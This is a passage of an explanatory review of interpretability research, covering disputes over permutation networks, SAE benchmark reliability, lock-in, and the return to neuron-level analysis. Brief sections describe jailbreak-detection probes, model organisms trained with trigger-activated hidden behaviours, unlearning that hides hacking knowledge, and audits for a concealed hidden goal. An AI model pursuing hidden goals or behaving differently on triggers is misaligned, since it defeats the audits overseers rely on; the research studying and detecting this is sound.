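The contradictory papers that Lan and colleagues use as an example both studied networks that combine permutations. A permutation is a way of rearranging objects, and there are 120 permutations of five objects. Doing one after another always gives one of those 120. The network receives two permutations and has to name the single permutation that has the same effect as doing both in order.

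*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) argues that a network trained on permutations turns each one into a matrix, multiplies two of these matrices, and looks for the permutation that matches the product. Clock arithmetic can work the same way. Adding 3 hours turns the hand by 90 degrees and adding 4 turns it by 120, so multiplying the two rotation matrices gives a turn of 210 degrees, or 7 hours. The network scores a candidate answer by turning the hand back by that many hours and adding up the diagonal of the resulting matrix. If a turn of θ is left over, the sum is 2 cos θ, so the correct answer, 7, scores 2, while 8 scores 1.73. In one such network trained on permutations, two patterns that this account predicts explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the output scores.

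Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks of the same design on the same task and found almost no sign of matrix multiplication. In their account, neurons test simpler conditions, such as whether the object that starts in position 1 ends in position 5. Suppose the first permutation moves that object to position p, and the second moves whatever is in position q to position 5. The object ends in position 5 only if p and q are the same. A neuron can test this by assigning the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five positions and subtracting q's value from p's. A nonzero result means that p and q differ. Neurons in these networks cannot output negative numbers, so a second neuron is needed to detect negative results. Twenty-five conditions of this kind are enough to identify any permutation. The permutations that move the object in position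 1 to the same position form a set called a coset, and the neuron responds to all of them in the same way.

Either method would solve the task, and much of the evidence fitted both. Stander and colleagues showed that a network that counts shared cosets would also produce output scores like those the matrix account predicts. Neurons that used one family of cosets could match either of two kinds of matrix, depending on the training run, so there would be two mechanisms under the matrix account but only one under the coset account.

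Experiments on the networks didn't settle the matter either. When Stander and colleagues swapped the parts that process the first and second permutations, accuracy fell from almost 100 percent to 1 percent, as their coset account predicted. But in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues ran the same experiments on a network that the coset account could not describe, and the results again supported that account.

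Wu and colleagues reconciled the two accounts by finding structure that both had missed. Each permutation of four objects corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves the corners of a tetrahedron onto one another. With five objects, there are five evenly spaced corners in four dimensions. A permutation g contributes this amount to a neuron's input:

f(g) = aᵀ ρ(g) b

Here b is one of the corners, ρ(g) is the matrix that moves it, and a is a fixed direction along which the neuron measures where the corner ends up. The formula contains the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues described. It also gives the same value for every permutation that moves the corner to the same place, and those permutations form a coset. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input has this form exactly when both earlier descriptions apply to it.

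They also tested all the explanations the same way. Each explanation had to yield a proof that the network gets at least a certain share of inputs right, and the proof had to take less time than trying all 14,400 pairs. A program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If the ideal network scores the right answer 3 points above any other, and that lead can shrink by at most 2 points in the real network, the real network must be right on that input. If the lead could shrink by 4, the proof fails for that input.

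Across 100 networks, proofs based on the combined account guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4 percent in about a third of the time needed to try every input, while proofs based on the coset account guaranteed 0 percent. The combined account's proofs guaranteed nearly 100 percent for about half the networks and 0 percent for the rest. In many of the networks where they failed, the weights didn't fit the explanation. The coset account's score of 0 is weaker evidence against it than it looks, since whoever translates an informal explanation into a proof may do so too pessimistically. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) and *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) both credit Wu and colleagues with connecting the two accounts, although Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks.

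Shared features probably wouldn't have prevented this dispute. Both groups studied the same task and network design, and both could examine the neurons directly. A shared list of neurons would have helped them see that they were describing the same ones, but not how those neurons worked together. To understand that, they needed a better explanation and a test that applied to all the candidate explanations.

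### One feature, many scores

Groups that share a dictionary may also disagree about what its features mean. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the labels of SAE features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They used four scoring methods and changed one thing at a time: the text dataset, the random sample of passages from it, the model that wrote the label, or the label's wording. They also compared different types of SAE.

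By the study's estimates, the four pipeline choices together always accounted for more of the variance in scores than the type of SAE did. With one scoring method on Pythia-160M, the random draw of passages alone accounted for 59 percent of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7 percent. When a paper reports better scores for a new SAE, the improvement may therefore be due only to a favorable draw of passages.

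The type of SAE may also matter little because the types are about equally interpretable. Lieberum and colleagues report little difference between three types in either human ratings or tests using model-written explanations.

To see whether the scores could at least rank individual features, van der Ben and colleagues used a standard measure of reliability:

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within each feature)

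Suppose two features have true scores of 0.8 and 0.6. Each is 0.1 from the average, so the variance between features is 0.01. If each score also moves up or down by 0.2 at random from one draw to the next, the variance within each feature is 0.04 and the reliability is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. The worse feature then scores higher than the better one a quarter of the time. With many features, these errors mostly cancel in the average, so reporting only the average would hide them.

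The next table shows the results for detection, the most stable of the four scoring methods. In detection, a language model uses the label to pick out the passages that activate the feature. Researchers usually call a reliability below 0.5 poor and one above 0.75 good.

| What changed | Reliability, Pythia-160M | Reliability, Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw of passages | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Collection of text | 0.15 | 0.41 |
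| Model that wrote the label | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The low reliability across different collections of text may be partly expected, since a feature for legal language should behave differently on computer code. But scores were also unstable between two collections of general web text. Reliability is also low whenever the features hardly differ in quality, even if the scoring is fairly precise. By automatic measures of similarity, the labels stayed much the same while their scores changed, so the scores may be a bigger problem than the labels.

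van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with several draws before interpreting any difference. Their reporting checklist covers the text used, how researchers selected the passages, the number of draws, the model that wrote the labels, and at least one measure of stability. It should probably also include the model that did the scoring, which they kept fixed and which earlier work had found to matter.

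If the field reserved the name "refusal" for features whose label scored above some threshold, whether a feature qualified would depend partly on the draw, which is a problem for a shared vocabulary of feature names. Averaging scores over several draws helps. If one draw has reliability r, the average of n draws has reliability nr/(1 + (n − 1)r). Reaching a reliability of 0.75 with the detection method would take 14 draws on Pythia-160M and 40 on Apertus-8B, which would multiply the amount of scoring needed.

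A better approach might be to define each feature name by a fixed set of passages. A "refusal" feature, for example, would have to activate on some of the passages and not on others. Any group could run the same test on any dictionary. Names matter less within a single shared dictionary, because readers can identify a feature by its number.

### Do the benchmarks measure the right thing?

Researchers also compare whole dictionaries. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applies eight measures to more than 200 SAEs. One measures how well the model still works when SAE reconstructions replace its activations, and another measures how well labels predict when features are active. Sparse probing tests whether a few features are enough to detect a known concept. A test for absorption checks for gaps in what a feature detects, such as when a feature for words starting with S misses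 some of them because other features activate instead.

The other four measures test whether researchers can change one concept without disturbing others. In RAVEL, for example, they try to make a model output that Paris is in Japan while it still outputs that people there speak French. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that confuses two concepts, such as profession and gender, and checks whether removing a few features corrects the confusion. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) checks whether removing the features for one category makes the detector for that category less accurate without affecting the detectors for other categories.

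Which SAEs ranked best depended on the measure. Matryoshka SAEs were worse at reconstruction than some other SAEs but came first on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity.

David Chanin then audited six measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. The audit had three checks:

- **Does the same SAE get the same score twice?** Chanin scored one SAE from Gemma Scope five times with different seeds. With 50 features removed, its TPP score averaged 0.094, but two single scores had to differ by 0.083 before the difference was reliable.
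- **Can the measure tell SAEs apart, and do scores rise with training?** With 500 features removed, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one.
- **Does the score track quality when the true features are known?** On artificial data, Chanin built a perfect dictionary for part of the feature set. At its standard setting, SCR ranked this dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. TPP scores at the standard setting had almost no correlation with how well an SAE matched the true features.

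Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP, two of the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs came first. The case for Matryoshka SAEs now rests on fewer results.

The most reliable remaining measure was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of the original five. It separated very different SAEs well but was poor at separating variants of the same type. When Chanin trained four close variants with three seeds each, a different variant scored best for each seed on several other measures. Reconstruction error distinguished the SAEs best, but a good reconstruction doesn't show that the features are right. Chanin couldn't check label scores or RAVEL against known features, because artificial features have no meaning that can be put into words.

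In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how well an SAE could score when its training was severely restricted. In one version, they froze every feature's direction at a random value and trained only the rest of the SAE. In another, they let each direction move only slightly, keeping its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. In a third, they froze the encoder at random values.

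| Measure | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Label scores | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These scores are so close that a good result on any of the measures is weak evidence that training found meaningful directions. But the restricted SAEs weren't wholly random, since some of their parts still learned. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also cites an earlier test of whether editing a few features could reproduce a specific change in how GPT-2 identifies an indirect object. Random directions did much worse in that test. The fully trained SAEs' advantage also grew when probing used five features instead of one.

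Korznikov and colleagues also tested four types of SAE on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the types explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. Researchers who chose a standard dictionary by how well it reconstructs the data could therefore end up with one that lacks most of the rare features.

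Scores also depend on how researchers average them. Most benchmarks give every feature equal weight, but Zhang and Wang (2026) found in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that the ten most frequently active features typically supply 7.8 percent of all feature activity on an input, even in dictionaries with thousands of features. Features that contributed the most activity also tended to be less interpretable and more redundant. So a dictionary can have a good average while the features that appear in most explanations are poor, and two groups could accurately report different scores for it because they weight features differently.

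### When the methods differ

A shared SAE can't show whether researchers should have used a transcoder instead, and the published comparisons conflict. According to Shi and colleagues, Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders matched or beat SAEs on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, with a lead that grew with model size. The first Gemma Scope release reported that transcoders did worse than SAEs at all six layers tested in Gemma 2 2B. Both comparisons measured how accurately each method performed its own task at a given sparsity.

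The models differed, so both results could be correct. The teams may also have tuned one method more carefully than the other. Dunefsky and colleagues acknowledged this possibility, and the Gemma Scope team listed it among its explanations for the disagreement. Publishing a dictionary of each kind for the same model would remove the difference in models, but each dictionary would still reflect the skill and effort that went into it. A fair comparison would use the same models and text, give both methods the same amount of tuning, and ideally let each method's supporters tune it.

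Accuracy isn't quite comparable between an SAE and a transcoder, because the SAE receives as input the same numbers it has to produce, while the transcoder has to compute them from different ones. A transcoder with a somewhat larger error could still be the better tool for tracing a computation. It would be more informative to test both on the same question, such as how the model's answer changes when an earlier feature changes.

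Groups using identical dictionaries can still disagree about how features affect one another. An attribution graph maps how features in one layer affect features in later layers. It usually estimates these effects from small changes instead of rerunning the model to measure each effect. But a TopK SAE keeps only the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero, so a small change can switch a feature on or off. Suppose k is 2 and three features have strengths 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9 before the SAE selects the top two. If an intervention lowers the second to 2.9 and raises the third to 3.0, the second feature's output drops from 3.0 to zero and the third's jumps from zero to 3.0. The usual graph keeps the original two features and predicts only that the second falls by 0.1.

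In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) studied five pairs of public TopK SAEs for small Pythia models and found that switching off one feature changed which features were selected in the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. For one pair, the usual attribution graph had a median error of 0.739, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1. Selecting the top features again after adding the predicted changes cut the error to 0.121. For a pair of ReLU SAEs, which do not fix the number of active features, the usual graph's error was 0.075.

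However, the corrected graph predicted the model's behavior less accurately than the usual graph. In a test of subject-verb agreement, its average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the usual graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. When one feature replaces another in the list, the SAE's description of the activation can change a great deal while the activation itself changes much less. Groups that use different graphs could therefore disagree about which features respond to an intervention mostly because of the SAE's cutoff. They could avoid some of this disagreement by rerunning the model, which was also faster than using the corrected graph for a typical number of interventions.

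Li also tested whether a graph made with one dictionary could be rebuilt from a dictionary with a different seed. Matching features one to one scored only 0.22, where 1 is an exact match. Writing each feature as a combination of several from the other dictionary raised the score to 0.57. Groups with different dictionaries can therefore translate some of their findings, but a feature in one dictionary won't necessarily have a single equivalent in another.

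### Which comparisons a shared dictionary secures

A shared dictionary works best when two groups make claims about the same feature in the same model, such as feature 6159, which the Qwen team made a claim about. Other comparisons require the groups to agree on more than the dictionary.

| Comparison | What a shared dictionary provides | What groups still have to agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one feature in one model | The same direction and the same rule for when it is active | How to change the feature and measure the effect |
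| Meaning of a feature | A number that identifies it | Test passages, number of draws and scoring model |
| SAEs, transcoders and neurons | Features for one of the methods | Model, tuning effort and a task that suits all of them |
| Two different models | Usually nothing, since each model has its own dictionary | Tests of behavior, or of what counts as the same concept |

Researchers therefore need common tests to settle most of the larger disagreements, including whether one decomposition is better than another. Wu and colleagues' proofs are a good example to follow because they measure an explanation by what it guarantees about the network, whatever parts it uses. But that network had only 14,400 possible inputs, so the researchers could also check every answer directly. With a language model, groups would have to settle for testing predictions on a sample of inputs and interventions, and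 agree on the sample before seeing the results.

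## Whether shared tools lock the field in

When many groups share a dictionary, each also has a reason to keep using it after something better comes along. Economists use the term lock-in for cases where a method stays dominant because other people already use it, even though a rival would serve everyone better. Two recent episodes suggest how strong this effect is in interpretability. One is the rise of SAEs after 2023 and Google DeepMind's later retreat from them, and the other is the return to neurons in late 2026.

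### How the worse method can win

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur modelled people who arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies. Some naturally prefer one and some the other, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. If several people who prefer the same technology happen to arrive early, its lead can grow until every newcomer from then on chooses it, including those who would otherwise prefer the other one. Nobody can predict the winner from the technologies alone, and it may be the one that is worse in the long run.

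Suppose 40 researchers use method A. It is worth 5 to each user, plus 0.1 for every other person who uses it, because users share tools, labels and advice. Method B is worth 8 plus 0.1 for every other user, but nobody uses it yet. A newcomer can work out what each is worth:

Method A: 5 + 0.1 × 40 = 9

Method B: 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 8

Method B if all 41 people used it: 8 + 0.1 × 40 = 12

The newcomer picks A, and so does everyone who comes later, even though they would all be better off with B. This can happen only if A has a head start. B is worth 3 more by itself, so a newcomer chooses A only when A has over 30 more users than B. If both methods had been available from the beginning and people had judged them correctly, they would have chosen B.

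Six of the 41 people are also enough to move everyone to B, and a single company team could supply them. If six switch together, each of them drops from 9 to 8.5. The 35 who stay behind then get 8.4 each but would get 8.6 on B, so they follow one by one until everybody has 12.

### The keyboard dispute

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that the layout suited the typewriters of the 1870s, which jammed easily, and survived long after engineers had solved that problem. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, and typists learned it because offices had the machines. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s with August Dvorak's rival layout. Typists who retrained on it supposedly became so much faster that the retraining paid for itself within ten days.

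Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the Navy's evidence poorly documented and noted that Dvorak had probably taken part in the study. In a more careful government test in 1956, typists who retrained on the Dvorak layout did no better than typists who got extra practice on QWERTY. If the Dvorak layout was hardly better, QWERTY isn't an example of a bad standard surviving.

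They also pointed out that harmful lock-in gives anyone who would profit from the better standard an opportunity to bring about the switch. In the example with 41 researchers, somebody could compensate the first six for their temporary losses, which total 3, and each of the 41 would eventually gain 3. A method's long dominance is therefore weak evidence of lock-in. A critic also has to show that a rival is better by enough to justify switching, and that people stay because others do, not because they think the method is good.

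### What could hold researchers to one method

Trained dictionaries are the most expensive shared asset in interpretability. Anyone can download Gemma Scope 2 for free, but a researcher who would rather decompose a model's weights usually has to train the decomposition first. Labels add to the dictionaries' advantage, since people can search Neuronpedia for features by meaning. Code such as SAELens also helps, although a good programmer can write an equivalent for another method fairly quickly.

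Benchmarks and reviewers' habits may matter more, because they affect what counts as progress. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, few studies rigorously compared SAEs with standard methods while SAEs were popular in the field. Most reported proxies such as reconstruction error. A researcher could publish a lower error without showing that it helped with any task. Neurons already have zero reconstruction error, so work on them could not show this kind of progress. Reviewers may have come to expect such numbers, but this is hard to document.

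How much these shared tools discourage switching depends on the alternative. Using a free dictionary is much cheaper than training a new decomposition, but no cheaper than using neurons, which need no training. Neurons also have labels, since in October 2024 Choi, Huang and colleagues released descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, along with the small model that wrote them (*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*). On automated measures, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's.

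### Google DeepMind's retreat from SAEs

Two teams, one of them at Anthropic, introduced SAEs for language models in 2023. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger and interpretability researcher agarriga credits much of their popularity to Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and the many young researchers he was mentoring. Some researchers had already given up on SAEs, but in agarriga's view the turning point came when Nanda's team announced it was disappointed with them.

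In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on a project testing whether SAEs let anyone do something new. They chose the practical task of detecting prompts that ask a model for something harmful. The difficult cases involved jailbreaks, phrasings that get around a model's safeguards. The researchers trained detectors for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B on 4,046 prompts that included four kinds of jailbreak. They tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, which included two new kinds of jailbreak. Some prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

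The linear probe did better than the SAE detectors on unfamiliar prompts. It scored 0.999, where 1 means that it always rates a harmful prompt above a harmless one. A detector with a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data, and detectors with about 20 features handled new prompts of the familiar kind but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had expected SAEs to do well on the unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can use every number in the activation, so it seemed more likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data than a detector limited to a few features, each standing for one concept.

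Smith and colleagues tried several ways of training the SAEs on chat conversations. These all worked about equally well and closed only about half the gap, so a lack of suitable training text wasn't the whole problem. The SAEs were also losing relevant information. A linear probe scored 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones when it read the SAE's reconstruction of an activation instead of the activation itself.

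SAEs did help in one way, by revealing a flaw in the data. One feature separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones by responding to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers fixed the data before training the final detectors. They acknowledge that the fix makes the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, since the linear probe might otherwise have learned the same false clue.

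The experiment doesn't show why the SAEs did worse. Harmful intent may be too vague an idea for a few features to capture, even in a perfect dictionary, or the SAEs may have missed the right features. Smith and colleagues suspect some of both. They wouldn't have changed direction because of this result alone, but other teams had reported similar disappointments. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had compared detectors on a wide range of datasets, and SAEs rarely did best. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods. They gave basic SAE research lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it, though they still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations.

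### Looking for things nobody has named

One of those situations may be the search for concepts that a researcher couldn't have listed beforehand. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that the bad results all come from tasks in which the researcher starts with a known concept, such as checking whether a text mentions a basketball player or trying to make a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. Such tasks can be done directly, by training a classifier or writing a prompt. In one comparison of 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected the concepts better than SAEs did, and prompting was better at changing the model's output.

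The good results from SAEs come from tasks where the goal is to find an unknown concept. Researchers have used them to study what makes readers engage with a news headline, or what a model represents after writing the first line of a poem. A classifier can't help with this, because someone has to choose a concept before training it.

This distinction explains the pattern well, but it doesn't show that SAEs are the best tool for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods could also reveal accidental patterns and bad data, the kind of discovery that helped Smith and colleagues. Under this argument, a shared dictionary also has a smaller role than some of its supporters hoped. Researchers could use it to explore a model, then switch to another method once they knew what they were looking for.

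The episode is mostly evidence against lock-in. Google DeepMind had made the first large SAE release and had as much invested in the method as almost anyone, yet it changed its priorities less than two years after the first papers. But Google DeepMind still published Gemma Scope 2 nine months later, and Alibaba released SAEs for seven of its models in 2026. People may have kept making SAEs because they were still useful, or because so many users already had the tools to load them.

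agarriga worries about the reverse problem. After Google DeepMind's announcement, people began to say that SAEs don't work and that researchers should do something else. agarriga calls this an overcorrection, despite having got no help from SAEs in research of their own, and lists changes to the design that nobody has properly tried. If that account is right, a few influential people can move the field in either direction, which is a different problem from being unable to leave a popular method.

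### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Researchers studied neurons long before they used SAEs, and they had reasons for giving neurons up. Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe three objections to neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Many neurons fire on unrelated inputs, and automated descriptions often fit them poorly. Representations seem to change from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. Some tasks, such as recalling a fact, seem to involve many neurons at once.

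Early measurements were discouraging too. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes two from 2023. In a small model that Anthropic studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Anthropic told the public that nobody could find a model's concepts by looking directly at its neurons.

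Superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, explained all this neatly, and researchers hoped SAEs would separate the concepts. A few people kept studying neurons anyway, and Arora and colleagues published results favorable to neurons in early 2026.

### The case for going back

Nick Cammarata, who helped find some of the original evidence for superposition and now works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, published an essay in October 2026 arguing that the field had misread that evidence. The essay begins with InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata found that with some ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same training data and model size, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

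Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts. One neuron in a small network might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for particular kinds. If superposition were the cause, neurons in the smaller networks should have mixed more unrelated things.

Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to detect several unrelated things started by detecting one and expanded from there. For instance, a neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it detected unrelated things.

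The essay's best-known figure comes from audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba. Cammarata counts a neuron's strongly positive and strongly negative values separately, as two poles. Roughly 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. These percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations a researcher includes. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and the whole essay a working hypothesis, and says it includes an overall figure mainly because early readers wanted one.

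In November, Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied a different Qwen model. In this model, a mixture of experts, each layer contains many small MLPs and sends each token to only a few of them. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the chosen experts, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They also traced what made each neuron fire and how later neurons used its output, and found that most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest.

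AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text seldom resembles the neuron's subject. A harder test was to switch a neuron off and substitute values that a model had guessed from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired this way. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons have unrelated roles, and the descriptions are most accurate for the strongest activations.

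### Three objections and some safety tests

Also in November, Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship program, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's running state as well as what makes it fire. Each MLP neuron adds a multiple of its own fixed list of numbers, so its output is simpler than its inputs suggest. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the name "John" more likely. The name doesn't appear in the automated description from Choi and colleagues' release, which covers only when the neuron fires.

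In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. To test the objection about layers, they moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. The objection about facts was partly right. Researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still understand what they do.

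The second part of their work tested neurons on safety problems. To detect harmful text, a Claude agent or a simple search picked neurons using their descriptions and the passages that activated them most, which required no labeled examples. Trained classifiers usually still outperformed these neurons, as they had outperformed SAE features in Smith and colleagues' tests, so training a detector remains the better choice when labeled examples are available.

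Neurons were more useful when the auditor didn't know what to look for. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a further-trained model with the same neuron in the original. They did this with model organisms, models that researchers have deliberately given a hidden behavior. Some misbehaved only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and the comparison helped an auditor find the behavior from the weights. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the training methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it.

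### What critics say about the neuron results

Cammarata's essay got a mixed reception. Newsroom America, in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), relays two criticisms from a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. The controlled experiments in the November papers partly address Potts's criticism but not Hilton's, because a person could know the main function of every neuron in a model and still not know how hundreds of thousands of them together produce an answer.

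That number is realistic. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models has to keep per token for its prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9 percent, the rise Tigges and colleagues had reported. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

| Model family | Sizes compared, in parameters | Neurons needed per token |
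|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's sparsity figure is somewhat flattering. Besides the experts it chooses for each token, the model has a shared expert that is always on, and Tigges and colleagues left that one alone. When inneratom-ai counted it, the model was keeping about 18 percent of its active neurons, not 7.8 percent. A more efficient way of choosing which neurons to keep brought the share down to 12 percent.

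These results limit how simple a complete explanation could be, but they are consistent with the claim that most neurons have one main function, since a model could use 286,000 such neurons at once. Arora and colleagues explained particular behaviors with far fewer neurons, so not every question requires all of them. inneratom-ai plans a separate study of the 90 percent figure.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) questions Goodfire's choice of texts. Safety researchers mostly care about unexpected behavior, the post points out, so descriptions should also work on unusual inputs such as jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. This is a good objection because averages can hide rare failures. A 2.9 percent rise in error could mean slightly worse predictions everywhere, or twice the error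 on 2.9 percent of the text. If a model behaved deceptively in one passage out of 10,000, the test could switch off the neurons responsible and the average would hardly change.

### Lock-in or a mistaken belief?

Neurons do look like a neglected alternative. They were always available, but for about three years most new tools used learned features or other directions instead. Some of the evidence against neurons was also thin. In one famous example of superposition, a car feature in an image network seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata, who found this example with a colleague in 2019, doesn't know of anyone who has published a second circuit like it.

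But Arthur's model doesn't explain how the neglect began, because neurons had the head start. Neuronpedia started as a site where people explained neurons, and OpenAI had an automated system for labelling them by 2023. If shared tools had determined what researchers studied, they would have stayed with neurons. They left because they found the objections convincing, as Cammarata did. They resemble Zollman's researchers, who stop testing a good option after some discouraging results, more than a newcomer who knows that B is better and chooses A anyway.

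People who are locked in have to switch together, but a single group can correct a mistaken belief by repeating the old tests on new models. That is roughly what happened in 2026. Within a year, three organizations had published evidence in favor of neurons, and none had to wait for the rest of the field. Google DeepMind retreated from SAEs similarly quickly, and Lindsey described a comparable change of priorities at Anthropic in December 2026.

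However, neurons are the easiest alternative to return to, so the fact that some groups did is weak evidence of how the field would treat a more expensive one. In the example with 41 researchers, the first six to leave A lose something until others join them. The groups that returned to neurons lost very little, because they had no dictionary to train and AI agents did much of the work of describing and choosing neurons. Someone who wanted to replace SAEs with a decomposition of the weights would have to pay for training and new labels for every new model. A large company could afford that. Lock-in is most likely among university groups that rely on public files, because they might keep using SAEs even if they believed the alternative was better.

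### Neurons as a standard

Neurons already have some of what supporters of a shared dictionary want, since they come with the model and don't depend on a seed. They would also cost less to label. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million MLP neurons. At the earlier price of $0.0235 per tested label, labeling all of them would cost about $31,000, or $63,000 with a separate label for each pole, compared with about $705,000 for the first Gemma Scope.

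A new model still has new neurons, so researchers would have to label them again. They also couldn't choose the level of detail, because the model's developers set the number of neurons. With an SAE, researchers can choose to have 16,000 features or 250,000.

A more serious limitation is that MLP neurons make up only part of a language model. Neither the attention layers, which move information between words, nor the running state that passes from layer to layer has neurons of this kind. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition to occur in the running state. That state has to carry everything later layers might need, so there is more reason for extra concepts to be packed into it, while superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If that is right, researchers could read the MLPs neuron by neuron but would still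 need a dictionary, or some other method, to read what passes between them.

Important concepts may also be spread across several neurons. The trained classifiers that beat selected neurons at detecting harmful text could combine many weak signals. A list that gives each neuron one label doesn't show which combinations matter.

Neurons could serve as a common baseline even if the field never adopts them as its standard decomposition. A group that proposes a new dictionary could, with almost no extra work, report how well the model's own neurons do on the same task. If the neurons did as well, other groups would know before they built labels and tools around the dictionary.

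## What the choice means for safety evidence

Before releasing a model, a developer may report that its interpretability team looked for a hidden goal (one the model pursues and conceals) and found none. How reassuring that is depends on how often the team's methods would have found such a goal if it were there. If the team used two methods, it also depends on whether both would miss the same goals.

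### What a clean result is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden goal. The auditor's method detects such goals 70 percent of the time and raises a false alarm on 10 percent of models that have none. The method finds no hidden goal in this model. Among 1,000 models like this one, 100 would have a hidden goal, and 30 of those would pass the test. Of the 900 without one, 810 would also pass. The chance that this model has a hidden goal is now 30/840, or about 3.6 percent.

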